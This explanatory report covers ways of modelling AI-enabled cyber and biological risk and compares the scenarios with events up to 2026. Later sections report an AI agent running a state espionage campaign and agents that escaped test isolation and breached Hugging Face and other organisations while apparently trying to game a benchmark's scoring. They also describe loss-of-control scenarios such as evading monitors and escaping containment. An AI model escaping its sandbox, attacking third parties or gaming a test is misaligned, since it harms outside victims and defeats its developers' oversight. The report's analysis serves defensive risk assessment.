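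The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. To carry the ranges into the estimate, the researchers fit a curve to each one, showing which values the expert considers more or less likely. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer then draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many times. The results might cluster around $300 million, for example, with a few above $2 billion.

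In each round, the computer takes every value from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will raise all four factors by 50% and another thinks it will change nothing. If the starting total is $100 million, the first expert's total is about $506 million and the second's is still $100 million, for an average of $303 million. Averaging the experts' answers factor by factor would instead give increases of 25% and a total of only $244 million, and would hide that one of them expects a fivefold rise.

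The spread of totals reflects how unsure the experts are about an average year, not how bad a single year could be. A rare attack on the scale of NotPetya may account for much of the expected harm. Such extremes are hard to estimate, and Murray and colleagues suggest modelling them separately. They also note that a decision-maker may care more about the chance of losses above some limit than about the average.

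### What SaferAI's nine risk models suggest

The researchers estimated the harm from attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI available in October 2025. They represented that AI's capability with the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench (55%) and an OpenAI coding agent on BountyBench (12.5%). Expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

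Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase in harm at the October 2025 level. This result is plausible because language models write well and can research their targets, but the benchmarks fit this scenario worst. Across the nine scenarios, the researchers found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the increase in harm.

The estimates fell only for ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts (the AI model that SaferAI prompted to answer as five cybersecurity specialists) answered that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to be an unintended result of how they gave their estimates. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim $1 million, but one in fifty costs $50 million. The average is then about $2 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million leaves out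 the rare $50 million attacks and so halves the average without meaning to. The simulated experts often narrowed their ranges in this way, so the two reductions are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

In some scenarios AI raised risk mainly by attracting more attackers, and in others mainly by raising their chance of success or the damage they did. No single factor explained most of the increases. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, although it tied for first in the invented example. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals who attacked more often would run short of infrastructure and attract police attention. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with initial access, execution and impact, but this varied a great deal.

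In the paired ransomware scenarios, the researchers found no clear sign that AI helps attackers move to larger targets. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more at large sites than at small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and warn against using the exact figures for decisions. One good reason to take the warning seriously is that eight of the nine scenarios rely on the simulated experts, so "seven of nine" is closer to one estimator's opinion on many subjects than to seven separate findings. The simulated experts also gave lower estimates than people did. The risk models push the estimates up by leaving out improvements in defence and assuming that attackers get past every safeguard, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

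A developer could relax the assumption about safeguards by multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets full access to the model. The result would be closer to what Meta judges in its residual-risk exercise, but the developer would need good evidence about how often its safeguards fail.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

An estimate of yearly harm helps with a release decision only if someone has decided how much harm is too much. American aviation regulators, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent limit for AI.

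Anterola and colleagues tried to compare expected harm with the billion-dollar figure in California's Senate Bill 53. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They then estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have through that interface. This implies that unrestricted public access would add roughly $67 billion a year.

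The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If Anterola and colleagues had used the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, the same calculation would give about $2 billion. They reasonably treat reported losses as a lower bound, and the resulting estimate still exceeds the limit. But the other inputs are their own illustrative guesses, so the agreement between the two results isn't strong confirmation. The Californian law also concerns a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of attacks. A model could therefore exceed the limit in this calculation by enabling thousands of small frauds, none of which the law would treat as a catastrophe.

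### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

SaferAI's networks describe particular attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks more broadly, to estimate the probability that a model raises a risk above an agreed limit. They object to thresholds that sort models into safe and dangerous, because the evidence is rarely that clear, and to undefined words such as "meaningful". OpenAI's 2023 framework included a figure, suggesting that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed it.

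An invented example shows how such a network could work. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can write expert-level phishing messages. The chance that phishing losses will pass an agreed limit is 50% if the model can do this and 5% if it can't. The overall probability of passing the limit is therefore 14%.

The company then runs a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and a less capable one passes 30% of the time. The model passes, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it is capable rises from 20% to about 43%, and the probability of exceeding the limit rises to about 24%. If the company had promised to add safeguards once that probability reached 20%, it would now have to add them, even though it still thinks the model is probably not capable.

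The same network can combine expert opinion with field data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an opinion as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. If an expert's estimate of 20% counted as two successes in ten attempts, and investigators then recorded five successes in 100 real attempts, the combined estimate would be seven in 110, or about 6%. This is close to the 5% in the field data because the real attempts far outnumber the ten assigned to the expert's opinion.

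The network can also include defences, which SaferAI's current risk models leave out. But it becomes unwieldy as it grows. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables can need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling an attacker and a defender who keep reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing but don't offer a finished threshold.

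### Using bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a less exact approach, adapted from methods used to assess nuclear reactors and other complex engineered systems. Assessors start with the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. They trace how each feature might lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their reasons.

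Each band often spans a factor of ten or more. An assessor might therefore say that an event has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100 chance of happening, without having to defend an exact figure such as 0.4%. Governments use similar methods. For example, the UK's National Risk Register places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

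Bands suit a subject with poor data, but they can hide large changes. If one band ran from $100 million to $1 billion, the near-tripling in the worked example would leave the risk in the same band. A much smaller change near a band's edge could move a risk into the next one.

| Method | What it produces | Most useful for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's scenario estimates | A range for expected yearly harm in each scenario | Finding the factors and stages where AI adds most | It covers only the chosen scenarios |
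| Bayesian-network thresholds | The probability of crossing an agreed limit | Deciding when to act, and updating after new evidence | The number of probabilities can grow very quickly |
| Banded risk assessment | A broad level of likelihood and severity | Searching widely for risks when data is poor | Large changes can disappear inside a band |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two methods after a workshop with 22 experts, and describes banded assessment as a foundation that both could build on. The comparison isn't independent, because people who developed each of the three methods helped write it, but it is frank about the weaknesses. Workshop participants thought that many current estimates were effectively lower bounds, because any list of scenarios leaves out part of the risk. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing which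 defence to improve first, but declaring a model safe calls for an upper bound.

The participants also broadly agreed that the field will need several risk models, as climate science does. Similar estimates from risk models built on different assumptions would justify more confidence, and differences between the estimates can show which assumptions matter most. This works only if the risk models are different enough, because two that rely on the same benchmark and the same few experts could easily share a mistake.

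### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the average success rates for each stage of an attack can badly underestimate the risk when attackers differ in skill, because those who pass one stage are more likely to be skilled and so to pass the next. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of four stages, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying four of these gives about 6%. But the skilled gangs complete the whole attack about 66% of the time and the others almost never do, so the average chance of completing it is about 33%.

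SaferAI tries to avoid this error by asking about attackers who have completed the previous stage. In the example, the correct answer for the second stage would be 82%, because most of the gangs that get through the first stage are skilled. The method works if experts answer with only those attackers in mind. It also requires that an attacker can't complete a stage without completing all the earlier ones, which isn't always true of the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK.

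Treating related values as independent also makes the final uncertainty range too narrow. If a model turns out to be better than expected at writing malware, it will probably also be better than expected at avoiding detection. A simulation that draws the two values independently will often pair a high value with a low one, so the errors partly cancel. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified.

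SaferAI's method accounts for some of the connections between factors. It links the estimates to benchmark scores, which captures part of what the stages have in common, and it takes each set of values from one expert, which keeps an optimist's answers together. Modelling every remaining connection would be difficult, because five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. With so little data, estimating those connections could add more uncertainty than it removes.

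### Benchmarks that models have nearly exhausted

SaferAI chose Cybench in 2025 partly because models still failed many of its tasks. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark from their own calculation. A risk model based on Cybench can barely distinguish between AI systems that solve nearly every task. It would give the same estimate for any two that solve them all, even if they differed as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on the Zero Energy range.

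Researchers can switch to a harder test, but they then need new estimates from the experts, because the old ones were about the old tasks. Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate attack, as their main indicator. But models were already completing it in some runs when the paper came out, so it may not stay useful for long either.

BountyBench is less saturated. Anterola and colleagues list the best result as no more than five of 47 tasks solved on a first attempt, and they keep the benchmark as a secondary indicator.

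### Biology has too few cases to count

The same formula could apply to biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars. But there have been so few attacks that modellers have to guess the number of actors, the number of attempts and the chance of success.

Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets an upper bound on the risk so far, but the bound is loose. If a kind of attack hadn't happened in 50 years and the risk had stayed constant, a yearly chance of up to about 6% would still be consistent with the record at the 95% confidence level. For an attack that would kill a million people, expected deaths could be anywhere from almost none to about 60,000 a year. The bound also comes from years when attackers had little or no help from AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI adds to the risk now.

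One way around this is to start from a hypothetical result. Luca Righetti and John Halstead have estimated how much AI would raise the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic if it enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a complex pathogen. A laboratory trial could then measure the real percentage. But the largest trial so far neither demonstrated uplift nor ruled it out, and the number of people who would attempt an attack is still a guess.

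This is why Anterola and colleagues don't calculate a total for biology. A range would depend on the same guess as a precise figure, though it would be easier to defend.

### Why give numbers at all?

With this much uncertainty, a figure such as $297 million can look more reliable than it is. The best argument for publishing it is that other people can see how it was calculated. A critic of the worked example might accept everything except the rise in attempts, because she thinks gangs lack the staff to attack more often. Her total would be $198 million. Both sides would then know that the $99 million difference comes entirely from how often gangs attack, and they could look for evidence on that.

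Numbers also make mistakes easier to notice. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If losses then stay flat from year to year, the mismatch needs an explanation. Someone who had predicted a "significant" rise could claim to be right after almost any increase.

People can also use the numbers without trusting the totals. A modeller can vary one input at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. If doubling the number of actors doesn't change which defence would prevent the most harm, a hospital can choose that defence without knowing exactly how many actors there are. But a developer that has to show its model adds less than $1 billion of harm a year needs a good estimate of that number, because it could determine whether the model exceeds the limit.

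## Have events and outside reviews borne the scenarios out?

Attackers have used AI models in real operations since at least early 2025, so analysts can now compare some cyber scenarios with events. The comparison works best for common attacks. No AI-assisted cyberattack has caused a catastrophe, so the worst cyber scenarios remain as untested as the biological ones.

### An espionage campaign run by an AI agent

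In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to do much of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the attackers connected the agent to ordinary security-testing tools. The agent then carried out reconnaissance, broke in, moved between machines and stole data, deciding what to do next and what to collect. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

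This is close to the last of SaferAI's nine scenarios, in which a top-level state operation steals data from a government. SaferAI had assumed malware that keeps changing its form, while the real attackers relied on an agent using existing tools. SaferAI's simulated experts had estimated that the AI available in October 2025 would reduce the harm from state espionage. At least one skilled group found AI useful enough to break into real targets with it, which counts against that estimate, though one campaign can't show that espionage as a whole has become more harmful.

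Large parts of the attack, but not all of it, ran without human intervention, which puts it just short of the fully automated attack that many company thresholds describe. Until 2026, Meta's first cyber outcome required full automation, so it would probably have excluded this campaign.

However, that outcome also requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and stolen government secrets don't clearly involve either. So the highest-risk actor that Anthropic's team had observed might not meet Meta's definition of a catastrophe. Meta wrote its framework for the very worst outcomes, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But real cases will therefore mostly test the early and middle stages of a scenario and provide little evidence about the ending.

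### What attackers ask for

Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that SaferAI used to divide its scenarios into stages. The account holders had used Claude for all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, some more often than others.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 actors |
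|---|---|
| Avoiding defences | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Moving from one machine to others | 6.5% |

The demand for malware fits DeepMind's survey, in which Google's experts estimated that preparing malicious tools took more of a skilled attacker's resources than any other stage. Attackers seem to be looking for help where the experts thought it would save the most effort. They may also ask coding agents for malware simply because the agents are good at writing code. The demand for help avoiding defences is more awkward for developers, because many cyber ranges have no security team defending them.

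SaferAI's estimates match the observed actions less well at the end of the attack. Its simulated experts predicted that AI would help a great deal with impact, the tactic in which the attacker does the final damage, but impact made up only 2.8% of the observed actions. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the accounts show what attackers asked for but not how much the answers improved their chances.

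Anthropic gives each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but attackers also asked for more help inside networks they had already entered. Searches for user accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

Companies and researchers sort attackers by skill, from novices to state teams, in nearly every framework, but an actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of its risk score. Squaring that figure suggests that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an actor used was an equally poor guide to its risk. The espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk actors used more.

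The group stood out because it built software around the model that let the agent link the stages of an attack by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for that ability. A risk model based on ATT&CK can include a better chance of success at each stage, or more attempts, but it can't separately represent an agent that runs the whole sequence. OpenAI's thresholds account for it better because they depend partly on whether a model can automate an operation from beginning to end.

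Anthropic's score adds up an actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who builds working malware still scores points if investigators find no victim. SaferAI multiplies its factors, so a zero for any of them would make the total zero. Anthropic's approach makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but a high score doesn't predict that an attack will succeed.

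The sample is also limited to people whom Anthropic caught and whose activities it could describe in detail. It leaves out attackers who used other companies' models, ran downloaded models or avoided detection, and they may be more capable.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models unexpectedly got past the controls separating them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. METR, which OpenAI asked to review the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

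Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to figure out how the test was scored. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on their assigned task.

Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reported. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models reached three organisations through misconfigured tests dating back to April.

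Meta disclosed a similar case in August. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes how Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed organisation during a capture-the-flag test. Irregular, the company running the test for Meta, had failed to block internet access. Capture-the-flag tests are among the simplest kinds of cyber test, and this one should have been among the safer ones.

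OpenAI's agents broke through the isolation around them, a problem that stronger barriers would address. Meta's model had a connection that nobody had meant to leave open, and checking the set-up before the test would prevent much of that problem.

Malicious-user scenarios assume that someone who wants to cause harm starts the attack. They don't describe any of these events, in which the people in charge wanted a test result. Many of the usual safeguards were useless because there was no criminal's account to close and testers had deliberately turned down some of the model's own restrictions to test its abilities. The scenarios were right about what models could do, since the models followed the expected stages of finding weaknesses and using them to enter a company's systems.

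### Did any loss-of-control scenario fit?

Meta's framework, published three months before the Hugging Face breach, has the most detailed scenarios for losing control of an AI system. The main framework includes four, and Meta describes two other kinds of failure that need more research.

| Meta's scenario | Status in the framework | Fit with the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them | Included | Partial, since OpenAI had underestimated the model |
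| Behaviour in tests fails to predict behaviour in use | Included | Poor, since the harm happened during a test |
| The AI disables or corrupts its monitors | Included | Poor, since OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model |
| The AI changes its behaviour to evade monitors | Included | Poor, for the same reason |
| People lose the capacity to oversee AI | Further study | Poor, since this describes a gradual loss of skill or understanding |
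| The AI escapes containment | Further study | Closest |

Even the closest match is only partial. Meta gives the examples of a model that copies its own weights out of the company, perhaps during an evaluation, and one that acquires money or computing power to pursue its objectives. It doesn't mention a model that attacks a third party to do better on a test.

Meta's planned tests might also have missed the problem. One of them measures whether a model can carry out its main task while working on a second task with a conflicting objective. OpenAI's agents had no such second task and attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of their main one, so a model could do badly on Meta's test and still behave as they did.

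The breach also didn't meet Meta's definition of loss of control, which requires that people can't feasibly regain the ability to direct, contain or shut down the system. OpenAI regained that ability, so the event is better described as a near miss. A framework that covers only permanent loss of control may give staff little reason to prepare for a temporary loss.

OpenAI had come closer, since its 2025 framework named the danger of a model getting past its sandbox. But the framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI gave no model that rating until September, so the rule didn't apply in July.

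### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI seems to have had enough information to act earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company blamed a failure of alignment (the models didn't act as their developers intended) as much as a failure of security.

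In August, OpenAI said it required isolated environments with limited internet access for training and testing agents, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 20 September, a research model in training still reached the internet by exploiting a network configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet connection, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* in the Russian outlet The Insider.

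OpenAI described the new arrangements in November. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors every internal deployment that can use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests simulate a scenario in which the model is the attacker and OpenAI is the target, a combination the misuse scenarios left out.

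Another addition is Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and that if Control Room itself fails, all requests are blocked. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Staff therefore have to justify running the job even if nobody has identified a particular threat. But a safety case can still omit a danger that its author didn't think of.

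OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after learning how the breach had unfolded, so the system should do well on that example.

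The September incident is better evidence because it wasn't a replay. Monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Control Room takes only 35 seconds. Detection and human judgement account for most of the delay, so faster shutdown won't help much unless they also become faster.

### Why biological scenarios can't be checked this way

A model can break into a company during a test because it already works on computers connected to other computers. It can't make a pathogen by accident, because a person would have to do the laboratory work. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the 2026 near misses. A developer could analyse suspicious biological questions the way Anthropic analysed hacking, but this would show who was interested, not whether they could have succeeded.

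The absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack is only weak evidence that the scenarios exaggerate, because even an accurate scenario might describe a very rare event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of experts thinks AI has raised the yearly chance of such an attack to 1%, while another thinks it is still 0.1%. Someone considers the two views equally likely, and then two years pass without an attack. The probability of this outcome was about 98% under the first view and 99.8% under the second. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to about 49.5%. If nothing else changed, it would take about 325 years without an attack to bring it down to 5%.

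A period without attacks also doesn't show that nobody tried. Some attempts may have failed unnoticed, and company safeguards may have stopped others. Developers usually write their scenarios to find out what a model could do without safeguards, so the absence of attacks while safeguards are in place doesn't test the scenarios directly. It also doesn't prove that the safeguards work.

### How an outside review graded the frameworks

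Reviewers can judge how well companies have explained their reasoning before any attack happens. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

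In their scheme, risk modelling is part of risk identification, for which the median score was 16%. Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how a risk could lead to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks.

The main complaint was vague wording, such as "as appropriate" and "may consider", which leaves companies free to decide later. An outsider therefore can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, a scenario can show how harm might occur but not whether that harm is likely enough to justify stopping a release.

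Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The equivalent score for risk analysis and evaluation was only 39%, the lowest of any part. Companies can borrow rules about boards and audits from other industries, but methods for estimating AI risk are still immature, which limits how much companies can improve by copying.

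The grades measure written commitments, so a company with good private practices and a vague document would score badly. The reviewers worked at SaferAI, which develops its own risk models, and they took their standard from an earlier framework that SaferAI's researchers had helped to write. A low score therefore partly means that a company doesn't follow SaferAI's preferred approach, though the reviewers' criticisms may still be right.

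Some of the documents have changed since then. Meta's 2026 framework names the executives who make the decisions and includes a log of changes, both of which address complaints in the review. The log also shows that Meta replaced "Stop" at its critical level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at its high level with "Deploy with mitigations". It gives no reason for either change. Stelling and colleagues had warned about unexplained changes, because without an explanation from the company, outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

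### How much should companies publish?

Meta withholds the details of its scenarios while it weighs transparency against security. The caution is reasonable, but it also protects Meta from criticism, because outsiders cannot show that a scenario was wrong without knowing what it predicted.

Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues favoured tiered disclosure. The public would get a risk model's general findings, while trusted technical bodies would get the detailed scenarios and figures, depending on their security clearance and legal role. Some participants thought that a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

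This compromise suits cyberattacks better than biology, where the structure itself may be sensitive. Even in biology, a company could publish the type of actor, the scale of harm, the tests it used and the result that would stop a release, none of which reveals how to overcome an obstacle.

Trusted reviewers also need to be able to choose what they examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, enough access to write a 91-page report on the Hugging Face breach. But it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had emerged in May. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks when it could have prevented the breach.

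Workshop participants thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it also provides services to. That would rule out some of the most experienced testing companies, including Irregular, which builds tests for developers. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to stay silent. The protection should probably cover only the disclosure, or companies could use it to avoid responsibility for carelessness.

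Tiered disclosure would be more useful if, before each release, a company deposited its full scenarios in confidence with an outside body. After an incident, the body could compare them with what happened and publish its verdict. Neither the company nor its critics could then misrepresent what the scenarios had covered.

### When has a scenario failed?

A scenario describes something that could happen, so it isn't wrong merely because the event hasn't happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, yet the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Workshop participants didn't agree on a standard of proof but suggested ways to check parts of a risk model.

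Researchers can test a scenario's estimate for a single stage by experiment. In the Active Site laboratory trial, for example, far fewer novices completed the core tasks without AI than the researchers had assumed. A scenario that relied on their assumption would have been wrong about that stage, even if the route to a weapon remained possible. The modeller would have to lower the estimate and check whether the conclusion still held.

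A conclusion can also be too sensitive to uncertain estimates to be useful. Suppose a developer judges a release safe because it expects 100 attackers, but would judge it unsafe with 150, and the experts' estimates range from 50 to 500. The scenario may be realistic, but it can't support that decision. Workshop participants also suggested checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. A risk model that passes these checks is consistent but may still be wrong.

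The Hugging Face breach exposed another kind of failure, because no scenario on the list covered a model that attacks an outside company during its own evaluation. The breach didn't make the scenarios about criminals or states any less plausible. But companies should count the omission as a failure of their threat modelling. Otherwise, they could add new scenarios after every surprise without ever admitting that the process had missed something.

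To catch such failures sooner, participants proposed recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. For a cyber scenario, these might include the assumptions that a person starts the attack and that test environments have no route to the internet. Both would have needed revision by the end of July 2026. Participants generally agreed that a fixed schedule of updates was not enough alone, and that events that undermine an assumption, new attack campaigns and much more capable models should also trigger an update.

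Meta already reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. It also promises to update a model's preparedness report if the model is involved in a "major incident". Muse Spark 1.1's break-in looks like one, but Meta decides what counts as major. It could reduce that discretion by stating which events or test results would make it rewrite or drop each scenario.
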